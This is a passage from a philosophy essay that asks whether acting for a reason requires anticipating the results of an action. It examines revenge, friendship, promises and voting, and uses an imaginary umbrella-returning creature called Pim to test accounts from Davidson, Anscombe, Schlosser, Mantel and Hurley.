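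The argument from learning has a weakness, however, because a robot with only cached action values can also detect its errors. Suppose its stored score for going left is 8, but it goes left and receives a reward of 4. If it moves the score halfway towards the reward, the new score is 6. It has learned from a discrepancy between expected and actual reward without representing room A. Chai and Railton define expectation as the capacity to assign expected values to available behaviours, and a stored score is such a value. So a system can have expectation in their sense without anticipating any particular result.

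Chai and Railton also treat agency as a matter of degree, which makes it difficult to derive a strict requirement. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is a limited sort of agent. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place to settle on a reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and switches itself on when it detects enough dust. Each has several of the seven capacities to some extent. Chai and Railton also allow an agent to decide on the basis of expected value "or other criteria", so it need not use expected value. One could argue that acting for reasons belongs to the more developed kinds of agency and therefore requires anticipation, but their list of capacities does not establish this.

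### The argument from control

A gardener waters his tomatoes every evening without knowing what water does to them. This is the right thing to do in dry weather, but when it rains for a week he waters them anyway, and the roots rot. His behaviour fitted his reasons during the dry weeks only because the weather happened to suit it.

Cases like this suggest an argument for the capacity version:

1. An agent that acts for reasons must be able to change what it does when its reasons change, and its success in doing so must not be mere luck.
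2. What an agent has reason to do depends on what its actions would bring about.
3. So the agent must keep track of what its actions would bring about, even in circumstances it has not met before.
4. To keep track of this and choose accordingly is to anticipate.

Support for the third step comes from control theory, the study of how systems regulate themselves and their surroundings. Seligman and colleagues take the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, to suggest that a brain can regulate its dealings with the world well only if it builds and uses a model of the world. Part of the model would consist of conditionals that give the probability that a behaviour would have a certain outcome in certain circumstances. Chai and Railton appeal to the same principle and add that an effective regulator needs a model of its own ability to affect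 the process it regulates.

Yet "model" has a weaker sense in the theorem than the argument requires. Roughly, Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system it regulates. Its responses therefore correspond to the system's states, as the symbols on a map correspond to places. Suppose a green lamp in the corridor comes on whenever the left door is the better choice, and a red lamp whenever the right door is. A robot with the two rules "green, go left" and "red, go right" would always choose the better door. It would therefore be a good regulator, but its rules contain no information about where either door leads.

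The two rules would be useless if a blue lamp came on, whereas a robot that could work out where the doors led would still be able to choose. This is the best part of the argument from control. Animal experiments provide evidence that looking ahead does give animals this kind of flexibility, and Seligman and colleagues describe several:

- In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to turn left in a maze to reach food and then damaged the part of the brain they needed for a left turn. The rats turned 270 degrees to the right instead, even if they had to roll or drag paralysed limbs. A habit of making one particular movement cannot explain this.
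- In more recent experiments, researchers recorded brain activity in rats that had reached a fork. Activity in each rat's neural map of the maze spread down one arm and then the other before the rat moved, and the pattern predicted which way it would go.
- Animals learned to jump a barrier when a tone warned them of an electric shock. They went on jumping for hundreds of trials in which they received no shocks. Seligman and colleagues infer that the animals expected jumping to prevent a shock, an expectation that every jump seemed to confirm.

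The jumping experiment is weaker evidence for anticipation than the other two. An animal that had merely stored a very low score for staying put would also keep jumping, because it would never stay long enough to learn that the score was out of date.

Seligman and colleagues don't claim that animals look ahead at every step. Rats soon learn to run past side channels that never contain food, and they stop exploring those channels in their neural maps. But habits respond poorly when an outcome loses its value, so the animal needs some way of noticing that a habit has stopped working. They argue that noticing this requires a model of what should be happening, and that control tends to return to the goal-directed system when things go wrong. This supports the capacity version but not the single-action version.

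In *Pragmatic Prospection* (2016), Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen note that people think about the future far more than the past, and argue that they do so to guide their actions. People first imagine what they want, usually with some optimism, and then work out how to bring it about. *Prospection by Any Other Name?* (2013), a response to Seligman and colleagues, agrees that thinking about the future is important but denies that psychologists had neglected it, and adds that it is compatible with automatic mental processes.

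Much anticipation may also be unconscious. Seligman and colleagues think that people usually simulate the future without setting out to do so, and often without being able to report it. If so, a woman who sincerely says that she had no result in mind when she acted may be mistaken, and her report does not refute the single-action version. But the more its defenders rely on unconscious predictions, the more they face the same problem as in the example of reaching for a cup, because a prediction somewhere in her brain may not be *her* reason for acting.

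The evidence is also weakest for actions like Ruth's. In their *Reply to Comments*, the same researchers "speculate" that moral decisions use prospective processes parallel to those in other decisions. The rats were looking for food and the other animals were avoiding shocks, and in both cases the result was what mattered. No comparable experiment in their work shows that someone who keeps a promise because she made it is choosing between predicted outcomes.

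The word "luck" in the first step of the argument also needs more care. Suppose that, after losing several crops, the gardener has learned to water the tomatoes only when the soil feels dry. He has no idea what water does to them, and he never thinks about the harvest when he waters. But he will stop watering when it rains, and this isn't luck, because he learned the rule by trial and error. He would go wrong with a cactus, but if acting for a reason required coping with every unfamiliar plant, most people who can forecast would fail too. He does meet Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard of responsiveness.

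The critic can also reject the second step. Philosophers such as Douglas Portmore, who hold that reasons depend on outcomes, will accept that step, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. Suppose on Friday Tom tells Ruth to forget the debt. She now has no reason to pay him. To see this, she needs to understand that he has released her from her promise, but she doesn't need a new forecast of what would happen if she paid.

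A different change would require foresight. If Tom had moved to Lisbon, Ruth could not hand him a banknote and would have to work out that a bank transfer would reach him. Someone who could never foresee such things would keep her promises only when the usual method happened to work. The argument from control therefore gives a good reason to think that an agent who reliably keeps promises in a changing world must be able to anticipate the results of the means she uses. It does not follow that any of those results is her reason for keeping her promises.

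## Reasons that are not expected results

Ruth's promise is one reason that does not look like an expected result. People also act because of an old injury, out of friendship, in a burst of anger, or because it is election day. In each case we can ask what the person values about the action, what results she foresees, and whether she would still have her reason if those results disappeared or turned bad.

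### What an agent can see in an action

The desire-belief picture allows for reasons that are not expected results. In the 1963 essay, Davidson writes that a reason explains an action only if it shows us something the agent saw in the action, which may be "some feature, consequence, or aspect of the action". So a consequence is only one of the things an agent might see in it. She might want or prize what she sees, or think it dutiful, obligatory or merely agreeable.

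On Davidson's account, the agent need only believe that her action has some property she favours, so whether she must anticipate consequences depends on what that property can be. When the man flips the switch, the property is that of turning on the light, which an action has only if a certain result follows. But Davidson also says that we can grasp the point of an action by learning that the agent saw it as a lie, an insult, the repayment of a debt or a knight's gambit. An act feature is a property for which an agent values an action in itself, such as being honest or being the repayment of a debt. Some items on Davidson's list may not be act features, since a chess player who sacrifices a knight usually expects to gain something by it later.

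An explanation can also combine an expected result with a feature of the act. In another of Davidson's examples, James goes to church to please his mother. Her pleasure is a result, but we still don't know whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it is his duty. If he thinks it is his duty, his reason for pleasing her is not a further result he expects.

Davidson's condition therefore allows reasons based on features of the act itself, but we need to look at cases to see whether anyone has ever acted on such a reason without some further result in mind.

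### Revenge and gratitude

Anscombe's example of a backward-looking motive is "I killed him because he killed my brother." Gratitude, remorse and pity are also backward-looking motives, although pity may concern a present situation. She contrasts these motives with mental causes. A man who knocks a cup off a table because something startled him can say what caused the movement, but that is not a reason for it. According to Singh, the difference for Anscombe is that an avenger thinks of the past event as bad and of his own action as doing harm, while a grateful person thinks of the past event as good and of her own action as doing good. Being startled involves no such thoughts. Anscombe admits that the distinction is not always sharp, as when someone says, "I put it down because he told me to."

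The avenger foresees his enemy's death, and perhaps his own arrest. A defender of the necessity claim will correctly point out that harm is a result, so the avenger does anticipate a result. If he knew that his gun fired blanks, he wouldn't pull the trigger, because doing so would not avenge anyone.

But the expected death is not the avenger's whole reason. Suppose his enemy dies of a heart attack an hour before he arrives. The avenger gets the death he wanted without risking prison, yet he may well feel cheated. Or suppose he discovers, just before he shoots, that someone else killed his brother. Shooting would still have the results he expected, but he no longer has his reason for it, because his view of the past has changed.

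A past event can't move someone to act unless he represents it. In Davidson's example, your stepping on my toes explains my stepping on yours only if I believe that you did it, and the belief explains my action even if it is false. So acting on a backward-looking motive requires a belief, but the belief need not be a prediction.

Gratitude can provide a purer case. Every June, Ruth puts flowers on the grave of the teacher who taught her to read. She doesn't think the flowers do the teacher any good. Nobody else visits the grave, and she knows the rain will have ruined the flowers by Sunday. Her reason is what the teacher did for her, and it would remain if the rain came an hour after she left. The example fits Anscombe's own condition awkwardly, since it is hard to say what good Ruth thinks she is doing. A defender might say that she wants the teacher to have been honoured. However, laying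 the flowers *is* honouring the teacher, not the cause of a further event, so this would be a wide outcome.

One could try to remove the contrast between backward-looking and forward-looking motives. Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, argues that an agent's motives are her "focal desires". A desire, for Güver, is a disposition to behave in ways aimed at satisfying it, and it is focal if satisfying it completes what the agent has set out to do. The avenger's motive would then be a desire to avenge his brother, and he is finished when he has done so. But we can't say what that desire is for without mentioning the brother's death. So even if every motive is a desire, it doesn't follow that every motive is a desire for a narrow outcome.

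### Acting out of friendship

Anscombe calls a third kind of motive "interpretative", or "motive-in-general". Someone who says "He did it out of friendship" invites us to see the action in a certain light, without mentioning a past or future event. Similarly, Anscombe thinks that "His love of truth caused him to speak" really means that he spoke *in that* he loved the truth.

Some motives of this kind do involve an expected result, even if it isn't obvious. Davidson discusses a man who boasts to a stranger out of vanity. Gilbert Ryle had explained such boasting by the man's general tendency to do whatever he thinks will win admiration. Critics objected that a man may boast from vanity just once. Davidson replies that even then, the man wanted admiration and believed that boasting would get it. Perhaps someone who acts out of friendship similarly wants some benefit and believes that the act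 will bring it.

The American philosopher Michael Stocker argues that acting for reasons does not require anticipating consequences. Hildebrand (2025), in *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship*, quotes a 1981 article in which Stocker distinguishes the source of an act from its goal. Someone might court a stranger so that they become friends, do a favour because the friendship would otherwise suffer, or go along with a plan she dislikes because friendship requires it. Friendship is her goal in each case, but she need not like the other person or be concerned about him. Stocker concludes that pursuing a goal, whatever it is, is never in itself acting out of friendship.

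Suppose Ruth takes a bus across town to sit with her friend Ben in hospital. She expects that he will cheer up and that she will get home late. If a nurse phones to say that Ben will be unconscious all evening, Ruth may go anyway, just to be with him. If the nurse says that visitors are making him worse, Ruth will stay at home, also out of friendship. Her friendship makes her sensitive to what happens to Ben, so it can lead her to opposite actions when she expects different results. Since her friendship explains why those results matter to her, it can't be just one of them.

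Hildebrand agrees with an objection to Stocker that acting for a friend's sake is itself acting for an end. The objection has some force, because on an ordinary visit Ruth is trying to comfort Ben, and his being comforted is a narrow outcome. If Stocker means that friendly acts have no goals, he is wrong. But the goal alone does not make the visit friendly, because a paid carer could have the same one. Ben is not a result of anything Ruth does, and "for Ben's sake" identifies the person she is acting for rather than a result she expects.

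Hildebrand mainly objects that Stocker makes friendship too pure. A newcomer to a city goes to social events in the hope of making friends. Someone who doesn't feel like visiting a sick friend goes anyway for the sake of the friendship, expecting that the warmth will return. Hildebrand thinks that acts like these can belong to genuine friendships, which seems right. But it doesn't follow from some friendly acts having the friendship as their goal that all of them do, and Hildebrand accepts that friendship at its best may arise purely from concern for the other person.

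One of Hildebrand's examples even resembles Ruth's repayment. In the film *The Fellowship of the Ring*, Sam Gamgee nearly drowns while trying to follow Frodo's boat and explains that he made a promise. Hildebrand sees the promise as supporting Sam's affection for Frodo. Neither the promise nor the affection is an expected result.

### Pleasure, relief and a good conscience

A defender of the necessity claim can reply to all these cases by proposing a hidden aim. Ruth enjoys Ben's company, and she would feel guilty if she left him alone. Paying Tom will end her unease about owing money. The avenger looks forward to feeling satisfied. Perhaps each is really pursuing a feeling, which would be an ordinary narrow outcome.

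Some people do act for such feelings. A man who gives money to a beggar only to stop feeling uncomfortable is acting for relief, even if he says he did it out of kindness. But the general reply depends on the assumption that if someone expected a feeling, she acted in order to have it. People foresee many results, including pleasant ones, that they do not act for.

Ruth expects to enjoy the visit because she is fond of Ben and wants him to be all right. If she were indifferent to him, an hour beside his bed would give her no pleasure. Her expectation therefore depends on a concern she already has, and that concern can be her reason to visit even if she doesn't expect pleasure. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made this kind of argument in sermons he published in 1726. The argument also applies to guilt. Ruth expects to feel guilty about keeping the money because she already believes she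 owes it to Tom. She might still pay to avoid the guilt, but we don't need the guilt to explain why she pays.

We can separate the two explanations by imagining a pill that would end Ruth's unease, make her forget the debt and have no other effects. If relief is all she wants, she should take the pill and keep the 20 pounds. Suppose she refuses and pays Tom. The defender could say that she expects to feel ashamed of taking the pill, but she knows she won't remember taking it. The defender could then say that she finds the idea repellent now. That may be so, but a feeling she has now is not a result she expects. Someone who still insists that Ruth must be pursuing *some* future feeling needs to say what action of hers would show otherwise. If none would, we learn nothing about her motives from the claim.

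The reply is appealing partly because the word "want" is ambiguous. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* distinguishes a weak sense, in which people can want to go to the dentist even though they find the prospect repugnant, from a strong sense connected with preference and pleasure. In the weak sense, Ruth wants to pay Tom, but it doesn't follow that she expects to enjoy it, let alone that she does it for the enjoyment.

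Stocker (2008), in *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*, the French translation of a 1976 article, gives another reason for distinguishing pleasure from purpose. He considers an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure. Love and friendship are among the greatest pleasures, so the egoist has good reason to seek them. But to the extent that he does things for a woman ultimately to please himself, he does not do them for her sake. Anyone or anything else that had the same effect on him would do just as well, and Stocker thinks this is incompatible with love.

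The egoist might therefore train himself to forget his egoism and care about other people. Stocker imagines him with a mental alarm clock that wakes him now and then to check whether he is getting enough pleasure. Such a life may be possible, though Stocker doubts it would be very satisfying. Even if it is possible, the example counts against the hidden-aim reply. Between alarms, the egoist does things for other people because he cares about them. He trained himself because he expected pleasure, but that is no longer why he buys someone a birthday present.

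Friends can still care about pleasure. *Consequentialism and Friendship* (Kapur, 1991) includes mutual pleasure in its description of friendship. But it distinguishes friendships that people value chiefly for their usefulness from "end friendships", in which one does not love the friend mainly as a means to something else, such as amusement or a better career. Ruth can expect to enjoy Ben's company without treating him mainly as a means to enjoyment.

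### Actions done out of emotion

In *Arational Actions* (1991), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse describes people who act on an emotion with no further aim. A woman gouges out the eyes in a photograph of someone she hates. Other people jump for joy, or kick a car that will not start. Hursthouse calls an action "arational" if the agent does it intentionally, does not do it for a reason, and would not have done it without the emotion.

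The woman foresees that the photograph will be ruined. She does not suppose that the person in it will feel anything, and she might attack it even if she knew that it would somehow be whole again by morning. By contrast, Galahad, a character in an older article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and someone has persuaded him that this is the most efficient way to destroy them. He has an ordinary aim and, unlike the woman, a silly belief about how to achieve it, so he would presumably stop if he learned that the pins did nothing.

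If Hursthouse is right, these cases are not evidence against the necessity claim, though at first they look like the clearest evidence against it. The claim concerns actions done for reasons, and Hursthouse denies that the woman has a reason. Hursthouse was arguing against the theory that every intentional action comes from a suitable desire and belief. Someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires anticipation can agree with everything she says about the photograph.

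A critic of the necessity claim must therefore disagree with Hursthouse and find a reason in the emotion. "Because I hate her" resembles "out of friendship", and it helps us understand what the woman is doing. Whether it gives her a reason depends on whether she sees anything in favor of what she does. If she thinks such a face deserves this treatment, she acts on a feature of the act. If she sees nothing in favor of it even at the time, Hursthouse's description is better.

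Bloom, in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, defends Davidson by arguing that supposedly arational actions either fit his conditions or are not intentional. Someone who screams in fright may not be acting intentionally, but the woman with the photograph is, because she aims for the eyes and knows what she is doing.

The first possibility is more promising. Davidson's pro attitudes include sudden urges, and a man can have a yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. We could then say that the woman has an urge to deface the picture and believes that she is defacing it. But this would not make her reason an expected narrow outcome. If she left the room and came back to find that the dog had chewed up the photograph, she would probably not be satisfied, because she wanted to deface it herself, not just for it to be defaced. If Bloom is right that she acts for a reason,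 her case supports the critic after all.

The defender can again suggest that the aim is relief, and some people do hit a pillow to calm down. Someone who hits it for that purpose has a reason to stop once she learns that it only makes her angrier. The woman in Hursthouse's example might find that information irrelevant.

### A vote that almost certainly changes nothing

A voter usually cares who wins, but she can hardly expect to affect the result. Paul Hurley's *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* quotes a 2001 article in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes this problem. Anderson imagines people who decide whether to vote by expected utility, the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. They conclude that a single ballot has a negligible chance of making a difference, so even the slightest inconvenience is enough reason not to vote. The same holds if they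 are altruistic and consider the inconvenience to others.

The expected benefit of voting is *p* × *B*, where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election and *B* is the benefit if the better candidate wins. If *p* is 1 in 10 million and Ruth would be 1,000 pounds better off under the better candidate, her vote has an expected benefit to her of a hundredth of a penny, which is less than the bus fare.

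The best reply is that an altruist should count everybody's benefit. If the better candidate is worth 100 pounds to each of 20 million people, *B* is 2 billion pounds and the expected benefit of Ruth's vote is 200 pounds, which is enough to justify a bus ride. So Anderson's argument does not settle the case of altruists, and in a close election an expected result might be Ruth's reason.

But people also vote where the result is hardly in doubt. If *p* is only 1 in a million million, the same calculation gives a fifth of a penny. Suppose Ruth would vote there just as readily. She might hope to improve the turnout figures or be seen by her neighbours at the polling station, but suppose she votes by post, tells nobody, and knows that one more vote will make no visible difference to the totals. If she would still vote, the defender has few expected results left to cite as her reason. She may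 value taking part in a decision that belongs to all the citizens, herself included.

Hurley describes another attempt to rescue a reason based on results, which appeals to the great value of a functioning democracy and its dependence on people voting. But the benefit depends on many people voting, and Ruth's own vote adds almost nothing to it. Theorists who accept this sometimes recommend encouraging citizens to believe, mistakenly, that they each have a reason to vote, or fining those who stay at home so that they do have one. Hurley thinks this gives a distorted picture of why citizens should vote.

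This dispute is about normative reasons, so it doesn't affect the necessity claim. Even if nothing counts in favour of Ruth's voting in a safe constituency, she can have a motivating reason, as Othello did. If her vote is irrational, it doesn't follow that she voted for no reason or secretly expected to swing the election.

Now suppose Ruth has a fever and would infect the elderly people in the queue if she went to the polling station. She stays at home to avoid that result, but this does not show that in other years she votes for the sake of some result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke that is funny but would embarrass someone. Its humor is still a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment is a stronger reason not to. Similarly, the election still gives Ruth a reason to vote, but infecting people is a stronger reason to stay at home.

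Some people do not let expected results outweigh certain reasons. Teichmann (2018), in *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?*, discusses Anscombe's description of a just person, who "quite excludes" certain actions from consideration and will not act unjustly out of fear of the consequences or to gain an advantage for anyone. A judge like this would refuse to convict a defendant she knew to be innocent, even if she foresaw that a riot would follow. Her reason for refusing is that the defendant is innocent.

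### Agents who can also look ahead

If even one of these descriptions is correct, people do not always act for an anticipated narrow outcome when they act for a reason. The visit to Ben, the flowers and the vote in the safe constituency are the most persuasive examples. Revenge is less clear because the avenger has to expect to do harm. The woman with the photograph may have no reason at all.

Cases with no anticipation at all are harder to find. Ruth takes a particular bus because it will get her to the hospital. She would not fill in her ballot if she knew that someone would burn it, just as she would not hold out Tom's banknote in a gale. These expectations help her carry out an action she has another reason to perform. Someone who claims only that *some* anticipation accompanies every action done for a reason can therefore accept most of what the critics say.

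The capacity version of the necessity claim is safer still, because the judges, voters and avengers in these cases can all foresee results and make plans. Perhaps only a being that can look ahead can make a promise or understand what avenging a brother means. Anscombe offers some support for this. She holds that practical reasoning concerns something wanted that lies at a distance from the action, and she denies that every reason for acting involves such reasoning. But she also argues that there would be no intentional action if people never did one thing for the sake of another. On her view, agents who have backward-looking motives also have forward-looking ones.

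To refute the capacity version, a critic would have to describe an agent that cannot foresee the result of anything it does but still returns what it borrowed because it borrowed it. A machine that hands back whatever it is lent would be easy to build, but the critic would still have to explain what made the loan the machine's reason for returning the thing, and not merely the trigger.

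## What acting for a reason could be without prediction

If a machine returns whatever people lend it, the loan might only trigger the return. A critic who thinks the loan could be the machine's reason needs an account of acting for a reason that does not involve foreseen results. Philosophers have proposed several accounts that might work, and we can compare them by applying them to an imaginary creature called Pim.

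When Ruth lends Pim an umbrella, Pim stores a record of what it borrowed and from whom. The next time it meets Ruth, it holds out the umbrella and loosens its grip when she pulls. It never offers to return presents, and it will lend Ben its own torch but not Ruth's umbrella. If Ruth tells Pim to keep the umbrella, it stops offering it to her. If it finds Ben's name on the handle, it corrects its record and offers the umbrella to Ben. But Pim cannot look ahead, so it never represents Ruth walking off with the umbrella, her gratitude, or any other result of what it does. If Ruth moved to Lisbon, Pim would keep the umbrella for good, because it could not work out that posting it would get it to her.

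### Taking something as a reason

People sometimes act on a desire and a belief while seeing nothing good in what they are doing. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, regards this as the most serious problem for the desire-belief picture. But it would be too much to require conscious weighing of pros and cons, since a woman who jumps into a river to save a drowning child acts for a reason without stopping to weigh anything. Schlosser proposes that people act for the considerations they take as reasons. Someone who is reasoning about what to do takes a consideration as a reason for an action if and only if she meets five conditions:

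1. She takes the consideration to be true.
2. Taking it to be true disposes her to perform the action.
3. She is aware that it disposes her to do so.
4. She is disposed to give the consideration as a reason when people discuss what justifies the action.
5. Her disposition to give it as a reason helps to cause, in a non-accidental way, her disposition to act on it.

Ruth can meet all five. She believes she promised, feels drawn to pay Tom because of it, and would cite the promise if anyone asked her to justify the payment. She feels drawn partly because she is disposed to defend such payments by citing a promise.

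None of the conditions mentions a result. Schlosser also argues that some reasons cannot be instrumental. If every reason for pursuing an end were that it led to some further end, the chain of reasons would never stop. It could stop at the value of an expected consequence, or at a fact about the type of action, such as that it breaks a promise. This argument shows only that the chain must stop somewhere. Someone could still hold that it always stops at the value of an expected consequence.

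A defender of the necessity claim might argue that the awareness condition involves anticipation. Schlosser suggests that people sometimes represent an action by running the mechanisms that would perform it, and such a simulation could include the sensations the movement would produce. In most cases, though, Schlosser thinks the consideration simply turns the person's attention to the action. She then represents something she might do, which is not the same as representing its consequences.

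Pim cannot talk, so it does not take anything as a reason in this sense. Schlosser says the same of three-year-olds and nonhuman animals, but allows that they act for reasons in less demanding senses. Schlosser thinks that if we agree on how these senses differ, which of them we call "acting for reasons" is only a matter of terminology.

Now suppose Pim learns to talk. When Ruth asks why it is holding out the umbrella, it answers, "Because you lent it to me." If it is also aware of the pull of the loan, and feels that pull because it is disposed to give such answers, it meets all five conditions without foreseeing anything. Answering a question truthfully seems to require understanding the question, but not predicting the effect of the answer. So a creature with no idea of how others will take its words may still be able to discuss reasons, at least by answering questions about them, though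 it certainly couldn't set out to persuade anyone.

### Responding to the force of a reason

Silverstein's *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* describes someone with an extreme fear of fire who hears an alarm and bolts for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave and causes her to leave, but in her panic she does not register that it counts in favour of leaving. Silverstein concludes that acting for a reason involves responding to the reason's justifying force, real or apparent, and not just to the fact itself.

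The obvious way to respond to a fact's justifying force is to judge that the fact is a reason, which Pim never does. Silverstein describes an alternative from the philosopher David Velleman. Someone can think about Superman without using the concept of Superman if they think about Clark Kent, because the two are the same man. Similarly, an agent might respond to justifying force under some other description. This works only if the property she responds to *is* justifying force and does not merely accompany it. So the proposal needs a reductive account of reasons, one that identifies their justifying force with a property we can describe without words like "reason" or "justify".

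Whether Pim acts for a reason then depends on what justifying force is. Velleman proposes explanatory relevance, meaning that a fact has force for an agent who sees how it would explain her action. Pim has no interest in explaining itself, so on this view it probably doesn't act for a reason. If instead a fact has justifying force because it shows that an action would achieve one of the agent's goals, then responding to that force means responding to an expected result, and the necessity claim is true. But if the force of a loan is simply the lender's claim to have the thing back, Pim may well respond to it. Silverstein's condition doesn't mention foresight, but we can't tell whether it requires foresight until we know what reasons are.

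Kieran Setiya rejects the condition altogether. In his example, a man runs out of a burning house, leaving his family inside. The man admits that the danger did not justify his running but says it was still his reason. Silverstein objects that Setiya cannot explain why the creatures that act for reasons are also the ones we can sensibly criticise for acting for bad reasons. However, it is doubtful that they are the same creatures. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, finds it natural to say that a cow might run at a dog because she wants to protect her young, even though we cannot demand justifications or excuses from cows.

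### Competence and credit

Other philosophers explain acting for a reason by the agent's abilities. Littlejohn's review of Susanne Mantel's 2018 book *Determined by Reasons* illustrates her account with Agnes, who butters some toast because she promised to make breakfast. Agnes must believe that she promised, and the promise must really be a reason to butter the toast. Her action must also manifest a competence to do what reasons of that kind favour. This competence consists of the abilities to form accurate beliefs, to feel motivated to do what the reasons favour, and to act on that motivation.

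The account excludes Davidson's climber, because letting go of a rope in a fit of nerves manifests no competence. It should also exclude people who do the right thing only because they expect a reward. Littlejohn explains that a mere disposition to do what reasons require might come from a "shabby" desire of that kind, and Mantel wants an account of actions that reflect well on the agent. So on her account, anticipating a reward can mean that someone isn't acting for the reason in question. Littlejohn is not sure that she succeeds, because a shopkeeper who cares only about appearing virtuous might train himself to be motivated by whatever the reasons favour.

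Mantel does not require the agent to think about reasons as such. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn can help someone for a good reason even though he has bad beliefs about what he ought to do. If Pim's records are beliefs, Pim also acts for a reason on Mantel's account, because it keeps the records accurate, they motivate it to offer borrowed things to their owners, and it can usually carry out the offer.

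Cunningham objects to Mantel's account in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*. On that account, each part of the competence reliably makes one thing match another, and a reliable sign of the thing to be matched is enough to trigger it. Cunningham imagines Cassidy, who is so ashamed of breaking promises that whenever she makes one, she represses the belief that she has. Her analyst tells her that these repressed beliefs make her right eye twitch. One day it twitches, she finds a lunch date in her diary, infers that she must believe she promised to meet her friend, and goes. Mantel's account allows that Cassidy goes in response to her promise. Cunningham doubts this, because someone who acts on a reason should be able to use it in reasoning, and nobody can reason with a repressed belief.

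This objection helps to distinguish a reason from a trigger. Suppose Ruth puts a red sticker on everything she lends, and a simpler creature returns whatever has a sticker on it. It will usually return the right items, but it is responding to the stickers rather than to the fact that Ruth lent those items. Pim uses the record of the loan, so it would ignore a sticker on a present.

Errol Lord makes a similar demand in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018). For Lord, to be rational is to respond correctly to the reasons one possesses, which are facts that one is in a position both to know and to use as reasons. A fact can cause someone to behave rightly without her using it as a reason. In an example from a review of the book, someone notices that the kettle has boiled, and this causes her to pour the water, but only by accident. Schroeder (2019), in *The Importance of Being in a Position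 to Know*, explains that Lord is also interested in creditworthiness, the achievement of doing what is right for the right reasons.

If Pim knows about its loans and knows how to act on them, it seems to meet Lord's conditions, and we may owe it some credit for returning the umbrella. *In praise of animals* accepts a similar conclusion about some animals. On some accounts, an agent deserves praise when the reasons that explain its action also make the action right, and the article argues that some animals meet this standard. It adds that excluding these animals could lead us to overlook people who act virtuously without realising it.

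Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard of responsiveness is easier to meet. Pim meets it because Pim would have kept the umbrella if it had been a present from Ruth. In their full account, the agent must be able to recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, some of them moral, but need only be able to act on one of them. Pim recognises such a pattern only among loans, gifts and releases.

### Reasons bound to a context

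In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether someone who has borrowed weapons from a friend should return them after the friend has gone mad. Pim would return them at once, because the reason to refuse concerns what the friend would do with them, which Pim cannot predict. An agent this limited might not seem to act for reasons at all.

But Susan Hurley allows that an animal may have reasons of its own in only a few settings, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". The animal cannot apply its reasons to other situations with the same logical structure. For example, a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C might infer that A outranks C, but be unable to make the same kind of inference about which tree has more fruit.

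Hurley offers the monkey only as a possibility, but she also describes an experiment with a chimpanzee called Sheba. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and Sheba got those in the other. She kept pointing to the larger helping and so kept getting the smaller one. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, which she had already learned, she immediately began to point to the smaller number. When they brought back the sweets, she pointed to the larger helping again.

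Hurley suggests that the numerals gave Sheba access to a reason that she could not act on when she was looking at sweets. But she may have had the reason all along, and the numerals may only have made it easier not to point at the bigger pile. In a later experiment, several chimpanzees chose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If their only problem was resisting sweets, this choice should have been especially hard. Three did as well as they had with two numerals, while two others performed at chance. Hurley prefers her own explanation but accepts that the evidence doesn't settle which is right.

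On this view, a reason is the agent's own only if the agent meets two conditions. The first is holism, her term for the flexibility with means and ends that intentional agents have and a salivating animal lacks. The second is that the agent can make mistakes, which requires a difference between acting wrongly on one reason and acting correctly on another.

Pim has some of this flexibility, because what it does with the umbrella depends on its record, who is in front of it and what they say. But Hurley defines holism by means and ends, and Pim has no end that it could pursue by other means. So Pim does not act for reasons by her definition. A critic of the necessity claim would need a broader holism, in which facts about the past combine flexibly with facts about the present. This seems possible, but Hurley does not argue for it.

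### Acting in the light of a reason

Niederl (2021) explains that Hans-Johann Glock believes animals without language can act in the light of reasons, but stops short of saying they can reflect on them, because reflection seems to require the concept of a reason. Some other philosophers think that even flexible animals do not act in the light of reasons. Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, points out that Glock's argument depends on an "objectivist" theory of reasons, on which reasons are facts about the world, so an animal can respond to them without thinking about its own mind.

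According to Niederl's *Why did the chicken really cross the road?*, Maria Alvarez argued in a 2022 reply to Glock that anyone who acts for a reason must appreciate that a fact favours the action. On her view, facts have the structure of propositions, which is too complex for most animals to grasp. Niederl answers that reasons could be states of affairs, which need not have that structure, and that acting in the light of a reason may mean only that the reason explains the action as the agent's own.

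Niederl also cites Melis and Monsó's work as evidence that animals can appreciate what favours what, but that support has weakened since Niederl and Virányi criticised the experiments behind it. They propose a better experiment, in which an animal can reach food through either of two tunnels, one of which is opaque. The animal has no reason to prefer the opaque tunnel unless a competitor is watching. If it learned about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, and picked the opaque tunnel the first time all three came together, no association from its training would explain the choice. It would be responding to how one fact changes the force of another. But this result would not show that animals can act for reasons without foresight, because the animal would presumably choose the tunnel in order to get the food.

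The two sides in this dispute disagree about how much an agent must understand to act for a reason, but neither requires foresight. Niederl and Virányi set a fairly low standard, on which an agent grasps that a fact favours an action if the fact competently attracts it to that action. Pim could meet this standard but would not meet Alvarez's, which requires a capacity for some kind of normative or evaluative thought, or Korsgaard's, which requires the agent to endorse its own motive.

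### One account or several

These philosophers may not all be describing the same thing. Butterfill distinguishes reflective from unreflective action and uses the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies and also appreciates any gift of flowers. The question is which of these facts is Ashwin's reason.

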